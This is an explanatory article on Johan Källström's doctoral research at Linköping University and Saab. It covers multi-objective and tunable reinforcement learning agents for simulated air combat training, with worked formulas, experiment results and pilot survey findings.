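# Johan Källström: reinforcement learning for pilot training at Linköping University and Saab

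## From Saab's training simulators to doctoral research, 2017 to 2019

Johan Källström is a Swedish engineer and computer scientist whose published work is about simulation-based training for fighter pilots. He studies how reinforcement learning can produce the simulated pilots that trainees fly with and against. In reinforcement learning, a computer program (an "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Källström did this research as a doctoral student at both Linköping University and the aerospace and defence company Saab, and defended his thesis on 8 December 2023 (Linköping University, 2023). The thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training*, proposes agents that can adapt their behaviour to a trainee's needs. He also co-authored *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes,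 Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), which is about agents that must balance several goals.

Källström holds a Master of Science in Applied Physics and Electrical Engineering from Linköping University. Before he began research, he worked in modelling and simulation for flight training systems at Saab, according to the biographical note in Källström and Heintz's *Reinforcement Learning for Computer Generated Forces using Open-Source Software* (2019). He was an industrial doctoral student in the university's Department of Computer and Information Science and in the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a national research programme. Industrial doctoral students work for a company but follow the same courses and thesis procedure as those employed by the university, according to WASP's *Industrial and Affiliated PhD Student Program*.

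Källström's supervisor was Fredrik Heintz, then an associate professor of computer science at Linköping and director of WASP's graduate school. Heintz was also president of the Swedish AI Society and a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. According to Linköping University, he is now a professor, co-directs WASP and leads the university's Division of Artificial Intelligence and Integrated Systems. His group has long worked on autonomous systems, including unmanned aircraft. In the WASP interview *Fredrik Heintz*, he describes the research with Källström as a basis for training systems in which people practise with and against agents that adapt to them.

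The research was part of the project "LVC Simulation for Improved Training Efficiency", which ran from November 2017 to December 2021. LVC stands for live, virtual and constructive simulation, which links real aircraft, manned simulators and computer-controlled entities for training. According to the project record from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, Saab Aeronautics coordinated the project and Vinnova contributed SEK 5 million through the seventh National Aeronautical Research Program. The participants divided the work into two phases, one for surveying and testing existing reinforcement learning methods and one for adapting algorithms to air combat training.

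Further support came from WASP, which the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation announced in May 2015 with Linköping University as host and a budget of SEK 1.8 billion (WASP, 2025). Källström also obtained a small allocation of computing time, as principal investigator, from the Swedish National Infrastructure for Computing (SNIC). According to SNIC's entry, the allocation, titled *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, ran from October 2019 to November 2020 and was linked to the aeronautical programme.

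In *Adaptive Agent-Based Simulation for Individualized Training* (2020), Källström set out the questions for his doctorate: how agents can learn to act as trainers for humans, how a simulation can automatically adapt its contents to one person's needs, and what people and agents require to interact effectively. He planned to start in gridworlds, simple test environments laid out like a board game, because a detailed air combat simulation takes a lot of computing time and a learning agent has to run it many times. He would then carry the promising ideas over to high-fidelity simulation, and finally run experiments with human pilots.

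### The training problem

Live flying gives a pilot the physical experience of the job, but it is hard to arrange. Aircraft are expensive to operate, airspace is limited, and safety rules restrict what an exercise may contain. Air forces also have little access to systems that resemble an enemy's. *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems using Machine Learning Agents* (2022), which Källström wrote with Rego Granlund and Heintz, adds that an exercise in the open may reveal tactics and aircraft performance.

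In a live simulation, real people operate real systems; in a virtual one, real people operate simulated systems, such as a pilot in a ground-based cockpit; and in a constructive one, simulated people operate simulated systems. Källström and Heintz (2019), in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Effective Pilot Training*, sketched an exercise that combines all three. A blue team flies real aircraft, which datalink and voice radio connect to a simulation network through a ground station and a gateway. Other pilots join both the blue and red teams from simulators, and software adds more aircraft to each. The pilots in the air still feel the g-forces of a hard turn, and the exercise can include far more aircraft than the air force has to fly.

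In Sweden this was more an aim than an everyday practice. *Live-Virtual-Constructive*, an undated project description from KTH in Stockholm written after a demonstration in 2016, noted that the country could not yet connect live aircraft with virtual ones. *The Future of Fighter Pilot Training?* (Woltjer, Ramberg and colleagues, 2024) still described the expected training value as under-investigated, although the technology was maturing. Källström and Heintz did cite an estimate that embedded training, in which the aircraft itself generates synthetic opponents, could make live training 30% more effective at the same cost. That estimate does not measure how much a learning opponent would add over a scripted one.

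The simulated allies and opponents in an exercise are called computer generated forces. In practice, they require staff. An instructor is responsible for what the trainees should learn, role-players fly as allies or enemies without receiving any training themselves, and operators steer the simulated aircraft by hand when the scenario departs from the plan. One person may have to do all of these jobs at once, which makes the workload high. Källström and Heintz warned that the training scenario the instructor wanted may then not be achievable.

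Better behaviour models, the programs that decide what each simulated aircraft does, would reduce this dependence. But the people who know what the opponents should do usually can't program them. An instructor has to explain the desired behaviour to a software engineer, who may not be available or may need several attempts to get it right. Aircraft systems and possible adversaries also change, so the training material falls behind. Källström and Heintz wanted a declarative approach, in which the instructor would specify an opponent's goals and characteristics in the usual terms of the profession and software would work out the behaviour.

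Researchers had already tried evolutionary algorithms, neural networks and dynamic scripting for simulated air combat, but Källström noted in his outline that operational systems made little use of them because their performance was limited. Learning by imitation was difficult because recordings of real or simulated air battles with human pilots were not readily available. Reinforcement learning does not need such recordings because the agent generates its own experience inside the simulator. By 2019, programs trained with it had also beaten human champions at Go and StarCraft, but the StarCraft result took computing resources that no training centre could be expected to have.

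### Reinforcement learning with one objective and with several

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a scalar reward, a single number that tells it how well it did. The rule by which it chooses an action in each situation is its policy. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, has five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

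r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after twenty steps adds only about 1.2 to the sum.

Q-learning is a standard way to find a good policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

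Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 6 more than the current estimate, so the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of the difference, to 4.6. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes a random one because otherwise it might never discover a better course of action.

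For a small problem, the estimates fit in a table. Aircraft positions and headings vary continuously, so no table can list them all. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network to approximate the estimates or the policy itself. Air combat is still difficult because sensors show only part of the situation, and several agents have to cooperate while others work against them. The most important reward may also come only at the end, when one side has won, so the agent must work out which of hundreds of earlier actions contributed to it.

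The reward is also difficult to design. A pilot must attack targets and protect assets while considering fuel, weapons and survival. To combine these objectives into a scalar reward, the designer has to decide before training how to weigh them, such as how much fuel a target is worth. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate. The agent receives a vector reward, with one number for each objective, and a utility function combines the results into a single number based on what a user wants.

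Källström and Heintz used the simplest utility function, a weighted sum, as their example. Its preference weights set how much each objective counts. Suppose a manoeuvre gains 5 points for attack and loses 2 points for safety. With weights of 0.8 for attack and 0.2 for safety, it is worth 4 − 0.4 = 3.6. With the weights swapped, it is worth 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. In the same simulated world, a bold opponent should therefore fly the manoeuvre and a careful one should avoid it.

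Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, described when choosing the weights in advance and training an ordinary agent fails or works badly. Källström and Heintz applied these cases to pilot training. The weights may be unknown while the agent learns, because the instructor finds out only later what sort of opponent a trainee needs. An instructor may also be unable to put a number on each objective but still choose easily among finished opponents that behave differently. Some users' wishes cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, even when the users know exactly what they want.

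That last case is easy to show with small numbers. Suppose that training has produced three policies for a simulated opponent, scored on attack and on safety. The aggressive policy scores (10, 0), the cautious policy (0, 10) and the balanced policy (4, 4). Let the weight on attack be w, between 0 and 1, and the weight on safety 1 − w. The weighted sums are then:

| Policy | Attack | Safety | Weighted sum | At w = 0.3 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.7 |
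|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 0 | 10w | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Cautious | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The balanced policy scores 4 for every w. One of the two extreme policies always scores at least 5, because either w or 1 − w is at least one half. No non-negative weights therefore select the balanced policy, even if they don't add up to 1, since scaling both weights by the same factor scales every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5). If the balanced policy had scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line and have the highest score for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

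Yet an instructor could reasonably want the balanced opponent. The aggressive policy does better than the balanced one on attack but worse on safety, while the cautious policy does better on safety but worse on attack. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy can improve on it in one objective without doing worse in another, and among these three policies, all are Pareto optimal. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case in which a mine owner prefers a site with some of each of two minerals to richer sites with only one, perhaps because it keeps different clients partly satisfied.

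A utility function that takes the lower of the two scores captures such a preference. It gives the balanced policy 4 and the other two 0. Regret is the gap between the best achievable utility and the utility obtained, so if these three policies are the only options and the instructor ends up with the aggressive opponent, the regret is 4. This kind of function makes learning harder because Q-learning builds its estimates by adding rewards step by step, and the utilities of the separate steps need not add up to the utility of the total. For example, if an agent earns (3, 0) at one step and (0, 3) at the next, each step has a utility of 0, but the total of (3, 3) has a utility of 3.

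Choosing between policies at random can overcome the limit of weighted sums, at least on average. If the software picks the aggressive or the cautious policy with equal probability before each exercise, the mean result over many exercises is (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Källström and Heintz mentioned such random selection as a way to cover more of the possible trade-offs. An agent can also alternate between actions within a single run. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapted from earlier work, the available actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step, and switching between (3, 0) and (0, 3) beats a constant (1, 1) on both objectives once γ exceeds 0.5. The example has only one state, so switching carries no penalty, which is unlikely to hold for an aircraft halfway through an attack.

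Random selection is therefore acceptable to an instructor who cares about the average over a long course. In any single exercise, though, the trainee faces an opponent that is either entirely aggressive or entirely cautious. If the instructor judges each exercise by its lower score, every exercise is worth 0, while the balanced policy would have been worth 4 each time. To get the balanced policy, the instructor needs a method that does not rely on weighted sums alone.

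## Agents with adjustable priorities and the first air combat experiments, 2019

The agent Källström presented in 2019 also relies on a weighted sum, so it does not meet that need. It instead lets a user change the preference weights after training and get a different opponent without retraining. Källström and Heintz called it a tunable agent in *Tunable Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulation using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented at a workshop in Montreal in May 2019, with tests in two small gridworlds. In October they reported experiments in Saab's flight simulator software.

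### How the adjustable agent works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a finished reward. Here it only reports what happened. At each step it sends an event vector e with one entry for each objective, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it did not. A reward system inside the agent combines the events with the current preference weights w into a scalar reward:

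r = f(e, w) = e₁w₁ + e₂w₂ + … + eₙwₙ

The same event can therefore be good for one agent and bad for another. In the first gridworld, the adjustable agent collects green, red and yellow items, while a second agent follows a fixed rule and pursues only the red ones. One weight each applies to the green, red and yellow items that the adjustable agent takes, and a fourth applies to any item that the other agent takes. The event vector is (0, 1, 0, 0) when the adjustable agent takes a red item and (0, 0, 0, 1) when the other agent takes one.

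Under the competitive weights (+10, +20, +10, −20), the adjustable agent receives +20 for taking a red item and −20 when the other agent takes one. Under the generous weights (+20, 0, +20, +20), it receives nothing for taking a red item and +20 when the other agent takes one. In both cases, it also receives small fixed penalties for each step and for walking into the edge of the grid.

Before each training episode (one run of the simulation from start to end), the program draws new weights at random, each between −20 and +20 in this gridworld. The neural network receives these weights as input alongside its observation of the grid, so it can learn a separate estimate for each set of priorities. Without them, taking a red item might bring +20 in one episode and −20 in the next, and the network could only learn an average.

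The agent observes the last three images of the grid. Two convolutional layers detect patterns in these images. The program then appends the weights to the output and passes the result through two more layers, which estimate the value of each action. The agent stores its experiences in a memory, together with the weights that applied at the time, and learns from random batches of them. This is the standard Deep Q-Network (DQN) algorithm, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Because the reward is still a single number, DQN needs no changes, and a designer could also use another algorithm instead.

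Axel Abels and colleagues had already proposed in 2018 that an agent could use one network or several to learn new policies as new preferences came up. Källström and Heintz instead trained a single network in advance on a broad range of weights, which suits an instructor who needs the opponent ready before the exercise starts.

### Two tests in gridworlds

Both gridworlds had 8 × 8 squares. Källström and Heintz trained the adjustable agent for 20 million steps and repeated the training with five random seeds (starting values for the random numbers). They ran 10,000 test episodes for each of four settings. For comparison, they trained a separate agent with fixed weights for each setting, for 10 million steps.

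The item-gathering grid held three red, three green and two yellow items, and an episode lasted at most 30 steps. The table gives the reward for a red item under each setting and the average number of red items taken.

| Setting | Reward if the agent takes it | Reward if the other agent takes it | Red items taken, adjustable agent | Red items taken, fixed-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | +20 | −20 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
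| Cooperative | +20 | +20 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Fair | +15 | +20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Generous | 0 | +20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The number of red items the agent collected fell from 1.43 to 0.06 as the weights became more generous, without retraining. In the cooperative setting, a red item is worth the same whoever takes it, so the agent saves time by leaving some. The adjustable agent was slower than its fixed-weight counterpart in all four settings. The difference was largest in the competitive setting, where the adjustable agent needed an average of 17.5 steps, compared with 14.2 for the fixed-weight agent, and sometimes ran out of time before collecting the green and yellow items.

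In the second gridworld, the agent had to collect two items in the upper corners, which were separated by a road. It could cross the road and risk being hit by moving cars, or take a long detour. The weights set the penalties for each step, for each step on the road and for each collision, while each item gave a reward of +50. The total rewards in the table below were calculated by multiplying the reported averages by the weights. They exclude the penalty for walking into walls.

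| Setting | Steps, adjustable | Steps, fixed | Collisions, adjustable | Collisions, fixed | Total reward, adjustable | Total reward, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 28.6 | 28.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Always fast | 14.2 | 28.7 | 2.14 | 0.86 | −124.1 | −234.5 |
| Fast and safe | 20.9 | 21.0 | 0.44 | 0.26 | −26.5 | −18.0 |
| Slow and safe | 25.3 | 22.6 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 61.2 | 69.9 |

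In the "always fast" setting, the penalty for a collision was 10 points, the same as for one step of delay, so the best strategy was to drive straight through. The fixed-weight agent never learned this. It tried to avoid the cars, often took a longer route, and collected an average of 1.80 of the two items. Källström and Heintz concluded that it had got stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small changes cannot improve although a much better one exists. The adjustable agent's one large win therefore reflects a failure in training the fixed-weight agent. In the other three settings, the adjustable agent scored between 0.3 and 8.7 points lower, which suggests that adjustability normally reduces performance slightly.

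In return, the adjustable agent needs less training. It trained for 20 million steps, while the four fixed-weight agents trained for 40 million in total and covered only four settings. Halving the adjustable agent's training to 10 million steps made little difference in the item-gathering task but somewhat worsened results in the traffic task, where the agent then needed 33.8 steps and collected 1.82 items under "always safe".

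Källström and Heintz acknowledged that both worlds were simple. The agent could see the whole grid and chose among five moves. Adding objectives would increase the range of weights to explore. The method can combine objectives only as weighted sums, because it converts events into a reward at every step. They left open how an instructor would find suitable weights and how people would respond to such an agent.

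### Further tests by other researchers

In *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) rebuilt the agent for a game in which two predators chase a randomly moving prey. They had to determine details such as the layer sizes by experiment because the 2019 paper did not include them. The weights set how much a predator gains from catching the prey alone or with its partner nearby. Both predators learned at the same time, and each drew its weights independently from five settings.

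The predators also adjusted correctly to weights between those five settings, making team captures more often when these counted more. This still held when the researchers added a third predator, which had been absent in training. Predators with fixed weights caught slightly more prey, in line with the 2019 results.

In *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, Malerba and Mannion (2021) returned to the item-gathering grid with utility functions that were not weighted sums. Some counted items of a colour only once the agent had enough of them, and others stopped counting after a certain number. At each step, they calculated the utility of the agent's running totals and used the change as the reward. In the earlier example with rewards of (3, 0) and then (0, 3), the utility of the running totals is 0 after the first step and 3 after the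 second, so the changes add up to the correct total.

The wider choice of utility functions helped the agents find good trade-offs more often than it helped them pick the one the user had asked for. With a medium-sized network, agents whose utility functions stopped counting after a certain number ended 31% of test episodes with a Pareto optimal result, judged against the results of every agent in the study. Agents with weighted sums did so in 14%. But 39% of the first group's Pareto optimal results were the right ones for the utility function in use, compared with 62% for the weighted sums.

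*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used three video games to show that the usual measures of multi-objective performance do not test whether an agent's behaviour follows its weights. Agents that did not use the weights could score as well as one that received them. The paper proposed a separate test of whether the result for each objective rises with its weight, scored from −1 to 1. The agent that received the weights scored between 0.70 and 0.87 in Tetris, but −0.66 on one objective in Snake, where a higher weight led to a worse result.

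Källström and Heintz counted red items under each of the four settings, so their experiment would have revealed an agent that ignored its weights. Four settings are too few, however, to establish that behaviour changes smoothly between them. Engineers now also use networks with adjustable weights outside training simulation. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) applies one to traffic signals that favour public transport, and *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies one to humanoid robots.

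### Experiments in Saab's simulation software

At the Aerospace Technology Congress in Stockholm in October 2019, Källström and Heintz reported their first experiments with the tactical simulation software used in Saab's Gripen flight training simulators. They began with a teamwork task in which three learning agents had to protect three sites from three attackers that followed handwritten rules. The defenders could succeed only if each dealt with a different attacker.

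All three defenders received the same reward at each step:

r = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from each of the three attackers to the nearest defender. If the defenders crowd around two attackers and the distances are 2, 3 and 40, the reward is −45. If they spread out and each distance is 5, the reward rises to −15. The formula rewards the defenders for dividing the attackers among themselves, without specifying which defender should follow which attacker.

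For training, the researchers used an algorithm called Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (MADDPG). While the agents learn, a "critic" with information about the whole team estimates how good their joint actions are, and each agent uses the estimate to improve its own policy. After training, the critic is no longer necessary and each agent acts on its own observations. Källström and Heintz compared three designs for the agents' actions:

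- **Direct steering:** each agent steered its aircraft once per second, without communicating.
- **Steering with messages:** each agent also sent its teammates three numbers at every step. The numbers had no set meaning, so the agents had to develop their own code.
- **Choosing an opponent:** every ten seconds, each agent chose an attacker to follow, and a separate controller flew the aircraft.

For comparison, the researchers programmed a team in which each defender always followed the same attacker. This baseline was strong but not the best possible, because it ignored where the aircraft started.

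The agents with direct steering improved quickly at first and then levelled off. They had to learn to fly to the right area before they could discover any benefit from cooperating, and progress after that was slow and varied between runs. The agents with messages improved faster and ended with slightly more reward. The agents that only chose an opponent soon performed almost as well as the programmed team.

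The last design, in which agents chose an opponent, also needed only a third as much simulation. Its agents trained for 30,000 episodes, while the agents that steered trained for 90,000. Each episode covered ten minutes of simulated time, so the totals were 5,000 and 15,000 hours. The comparison does not isolate the value of learning at a higher level, because the controller had already solved part of the task by flying the aircraft to the right place. The learning team also did not clearly beat a simple rule.

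In a related but harder task, three agents had to divide three destinations among themselves. The agents that steered directly soon settled on a poor solution, although they did better when they started closer. Some of the agents that chose a destination matched the programmed team, but others struggled in some episodes. The researchers suspected that destinations close together made it hard to tell from observation alone which one a teammate had chosen.

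The final experiment brought the adjustable agent into the same software. A single simulated pilot had to reach a destination beyond a danger zone while balancing time against safety. The vector reward had three parts: progress towards the destination, a penalty of 0.5 for every second, and a penalty that grew with the pilot's depth inside the zone. Progress always had a weight of 1, while a number θ set the priorities by giving time a weight of θ and safety a weight of 1 − θ. Lowering θ from 0.95 to 0.75 makes the weight on safety five times as large. The printed formula has θ − 1 instead of 1 − θ, apparently a sign error, since it would reward the pilot for entering the zone.

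Källström and Heintz trained fixed-weight agents for 10 million steps at each of three values of θ: 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. They trained the adjustable agent for 30 million steps, the same total as for the three fixed settings, and drew θ at random between 0.75 and 1 before each episode.

The adjustable agent was competitive at 0.95 and 0.85 but did worse at 0.75. One of its five training runs produced an agent that failed to reach the destination at that setting, which lowered the average. The other four did not fail this way, so the method could work at 0.75, but an instructor would need to test each trained agent across its full range before using it. Källström's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training*, later introduced an agent of this kind called T-Actor.

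In the slides for his talk, Källström concluded that agents could learn cooperation and priorities in simple scenarios, but that finding good policies might take many simulations. The experiments involved no human pilots, and he listed tests of training value in manned simulators as future work.

### Connecting a simulator to learning software

Källström and Heintz used open-source software to connect a military simulator to a reinforcement learning program, two systems that do not normally work together. They made the simulator follow the interface of OpenAI Gym, a library of standard test problems. Many published learning algorithms already supported that interface, so the researchers could try them without rewriting each one. They described this work for I/ITSEC, a large American conference on military training and simulation.

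At each step, the learning program chooses an action. One component translates it into a message for the simulator, which may run on another computer. The simulator carries out the action and returns the new situation. Another component converts this into an observation for the agent, and a third calculates the reward. Other components set up the scenario, determine when it ends and draw a map that helps with finding errors. ZeroMQ, a messaging library, carries the data, and Google's protocol buffers define its format, so a simulator in C++ can exchange data with a learning program in Python.

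Changing the exercise still requires a programmer, who can replace one component and keep the rest. Källström and Heintz noted that ordinary users of a training system might not understand how to configure the learning. The interface did not yet give instructors the declarative approach the researchers wanted.

They also listed obstacles that the usual test problems often lack. Besides coming late, rewards may be so sparse that random exploration never reaches one. One remedy is a curriculum, in which the agent first starts near its goal and then gradually further away. Another is to add a reward for progress. Andrew Ng and colleagues had shown in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a "potential" φ(s), and the agent receives an extra reward when it moves to a new state s′:

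F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Källström and Heintz warned that this can have odd effects, such as rewarding an agent for moving away from its goal. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent is 200 units away, moving one unit closer earns −0.99 × 199 + 200 = 2.99, but moving one unit away still earns 1.01. With γ = 1, the two rewards become +1 and −1. The pilot in the danger-zone experiment had this same reward for progress and a discount factor of 1, so it avoided the problem.

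Another obstacle is that agents observe only part of the situation, and electronic warfare can make this worse. To address this, Källström and Heintz suggested models that predict what other agents will do. It is harder to reduce the amount of resource-intensive simulation that learning requires. This requirement made it difficult for an agent to keep learning during a training course, which would have been the most direct way to adapt it to a trainee.

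Even a well-trained agent could cause difficulties in the debriefing, because instructors need to explain to trainees why the simulated aircraft acted as they did, and a neural network does not provide those reasons.

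## Pilot training studies and joint papers, 2020 to 2022

In *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Källström and Heintz studied how agents can learn when rewards are rare and how a team of agents can share adjustable priorities, two problems the 2019 experiments had left open. They used a detailed simulator from an operational training system and again trained the agents with MADDPG, whose critic uses information about the whole team during learning.

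Interviews with experienced pilots had suggested three uses for such agents, and each needs different rewards. If an instructor wants opponents to follow a particular doctrine, the designer can build expert knowledge into frequent rewards. An opponent meant to expose flaws in experienced pilots' tactics needs rare, general rewards, since detailed guidance might keep it from finding better tactics. Opponents that vary with the trainee must practise many sets of priorities while they learn.

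### Two aircraft learn to cooperate

In the first scenario, two aircraft had to visit three sites as quickly as possible. The sites lay at random positions in a circle with a radius of 20 km, and the aircraft started on its edge. Each agent knew where the sites and the other aircraft were. Every second it received the reward

r = 50n − 1

where n is the number of sites it had just reached. An episode ended when the pair had visited all three sites, or after 300 seconds. A pair that reached no site therefore lost 600 points, while a pair that needed 100 seconds for all three scored 150 − 200 = −50.

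An untrained agent rarely comes across a site in so large an area, so the researchers tried three curricula that increased the radius from 5 km to 20 km over 50,000 episodes. They compared these with training on an area of fixed size. The table gives the average total reward of the pair.

| Training | Tested at 5 km | Tested at 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km only | 58.3 | −454.1 |
| 10 km only | – | −403.7 |
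| 20 km only | – | −587.0 |
| Curriculum, early move to large areas | 80.8 | −146.1 |
| Curriculum, late move to large areas | 60.8 | −184.5 |
| Curriculum, small areas kept in the mix | 81.4 | −177.0 |

Agents that trained only on the full area learned almost nothing, scoring close to the −600 given for reaching no site. Training on the smallest area did not transfer to the full area either. Källström and Heintz suspected that those agents had never learned to divide the sites between them, because doing so hardly matters in a small circle. All three curricula produced far better results. It is less certain which curriculum is best, because their scores on the full area are within 38 points of each other and the standard deviations are between 136 and 156.

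The second scenario again used adjustable priorities. One aircraft escorted another towards a defended target, and the pair could either fly straight in or first take up a safer formation. The reward had the same form as in the 2019 danger-zone experiment, with time weighted by θ and safety by 1 − θ. Safety here depended on the formation.

This time the program drew a value of θ between 0.2 and 0.8 before each episode. For comparison, the researchers trained the same agents with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. Scores closer to zero are better.

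| Weight on time, θ | Safety, MADDPG | Safety, DDPG | Time, MADDPG | Time, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −358.1 | −507.2 | −396.4 | −346.6 |
| 0.5 | −399.5 | −525.1 | −349.6 | −338.0 |
| 0.8 | −485.1 | −561.6 | −339.0 | −337.7 |

Both aircraft lose a point per second, so the MADDPG pair took about 198 seconds at the cautious setting and 170 at the bold one. The DDPG pair went from 173 seconds to 169, a difference a trainee would hardly notice. On average, the MADDPG pair at its boldest was faster and safer than the DDPG pair at its most cautious. However, results varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of about 270 to 370 points for safety.

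These agents had an easier task than the ones that visited sites. They set their speed and chose whether to head towards the target or towards their place in the formation, a position the designers had worked out by hand. The designers had also scaled the parts of the reward so that none would dominate. Källström and Heintz acknowledged that such tuning takes time and is hard in complex scenarios, and they hoped that demonstrations by pilots could replace some of it.

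### What pilots asked for

For their 2022 article in *The Aeronautical Journal*, Källström, Rego Granlund and Heintz interviewed three pilots repeatedly and used the answers to write a survey, which 25 pilots completed. The participants were experienced fighter pilots from the Swedish Air Force and test pilots from Saab. They rated nine statements about simulated pilots from 1 to 10, separately for three phases of training. In basic training, a pilot who can already fly learns a new aircraft. Tactical procedure training covers sensors, data links and weapons in typical combat situations, and mission training covers whole operations flown as a team.

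The pilots' answers differed sharply between training phases. For basic training, they gave low scores to challenging opponents and modest ones to advanced tactics. Someone who is learning to operate a new radar needs a target that flies a known route, because an unpredictable one is a distraction. For mission training, they gave high scores to advanced tactics, adherence to an adversary's doctrine and an element of surprise. In every phase, they wanted to be able to make behaviour predictable and to have explanations for the debriefing. Opinions on voice communication were divided, but some interviewees thought it feasible because pilots' radio messages follow a fixed protocol.

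Pilots also wanted simulated opponents to make mistakes. A human role-player who faces a weaker trainee will sometimes make a small error on purpose and expect the trainee to exploit it. Trainees can't practice this against an agent that always evades perfectly. One pilot's ideal agent would act as the perfect instructor and adapt to whatever the trainee needed at the time.

The three researchers cautioned that their sample was small. It also consisted of experienced pilots, so the results reflect what those pilots think trainees need. No one measured whether trainees learn more from such opponents.

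The survey implies that the right balance between attack, safety and fuel depends on the phase of training, and the interviews indicate that it also depends on the trainee. Multi-objective learning is practical here because vector rewards let an instructor pick a suitable policy when the trainee arrives, without waiting for engineers to train a new agent. Preference weights alone, however, do not provide mistakes or explanations.

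### Flying with the agents

The same article describes a small trial with people. The researchers took three agents trained on the 2019 task of protecting sites from intruders, moved them to a more compact scenario and let a person with a joystick replace one of them. The participants were three simulator engineers, who each flew five runs. Two had extensive flying experience, but none had been a fighter pilot.

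Mixed teams and all-agent teams both succeeded in 80% of runs, but the humans and agents flew differently. When two aircraft went for the same intruder, the humans quickly noticed and switched targets, while an agent might carry on. The agents also turned constantly where the humans flew straight.

Källström and his co-authors traced these habits to the design of the agents. The agents' actions were turns, repeated every second, and the reward did not discourage needless ones. A penalty for harsh manoeuvres might help. The 2019 design, in which agents only chose whom to follow, might also help because each agent could announce its choice over the data link. Its teammates would then know its intention, and the instructor could explain it in the debriefing. If agents could also observe which intruders their teammates had chosen, they could avoid the conflicts more easily. The researchers did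 not test these changes.

This trial was smaller than the project members had intended. In their final report to Vinnova, updated in February 2022, they wrote that challenges in the air combat domain had led them to work more on algorithms, and less on evaluations with pilots in the loop, than planned. They placed the resulting knowledge at a low technology readiness level, meaning an early stage of development.

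### A training system that adapts

The article also proposes a system with two kinds of learning agent. A "synthetic trainer" flies in the exercise as an opponent or teammate. Its vector reward covers factors such as position, detection and resource use, and a utility function sets its priorities. A "scenario adaptation agent" works between sessions. It uses the trainee's results to estimate strengths and weaknesses, then changes the next exercise and the simulated pilots' priorities. Its reward is the trainee's improvement over time.

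That last reward would be hard to learn from, because the agents in the trial needed 90,000 episodes and no air force can run that many courses with human trainees. A related problem is that the synthetic trainer learns alongside other programs and works with people only afterwards. The researchers suggested training it with a varied population of simulated partners, hoping that human behaviour would not fall too far outside the range of theirs. They presented the system as a framework for future research.

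### The Practical Guide

Before an instructor can choose among policies, someone has to decide which ones the software should learn. An 18-author team led by Conor Hayes and Roxana Rădulescu addressed that question for multi-objective problems in general. Källström was the fourth author of their guide, which they wrote for people who already know ordinary reinforcement learning.

They begin by describing how engineers usually handle several goals. An engineer assigns points to events, trains an agent, watches it, then changes the points and repeats the process until the behaviour is acceptable. The engineer sees only a few of the possible trade-offs and may miss a much better one. The engineer also ends up making choices that belong to someone else, such as how much flood risk a town should accept in return for electricity.

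A single score also does little to explain a decision afterwards. A robot asked why it did not swerve to save a vase could report only that swerving would have lowered its expected score by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute the robot's estimate or its priorities.

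As evidence, the guide cites two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found better policies. This is a single example, but it shows that a team can settle for acceptable results without knowing that better ones are possible.

Hayes and colleagues advise developers to begin by finding out what they can about the user's preferences and deciding whether the agent may choose between policies at random. The answers determine the set of policies the user could need, so developers should identify that set before selecting an algorithm. If it contains several policies, they must also design a way for the user to choose.

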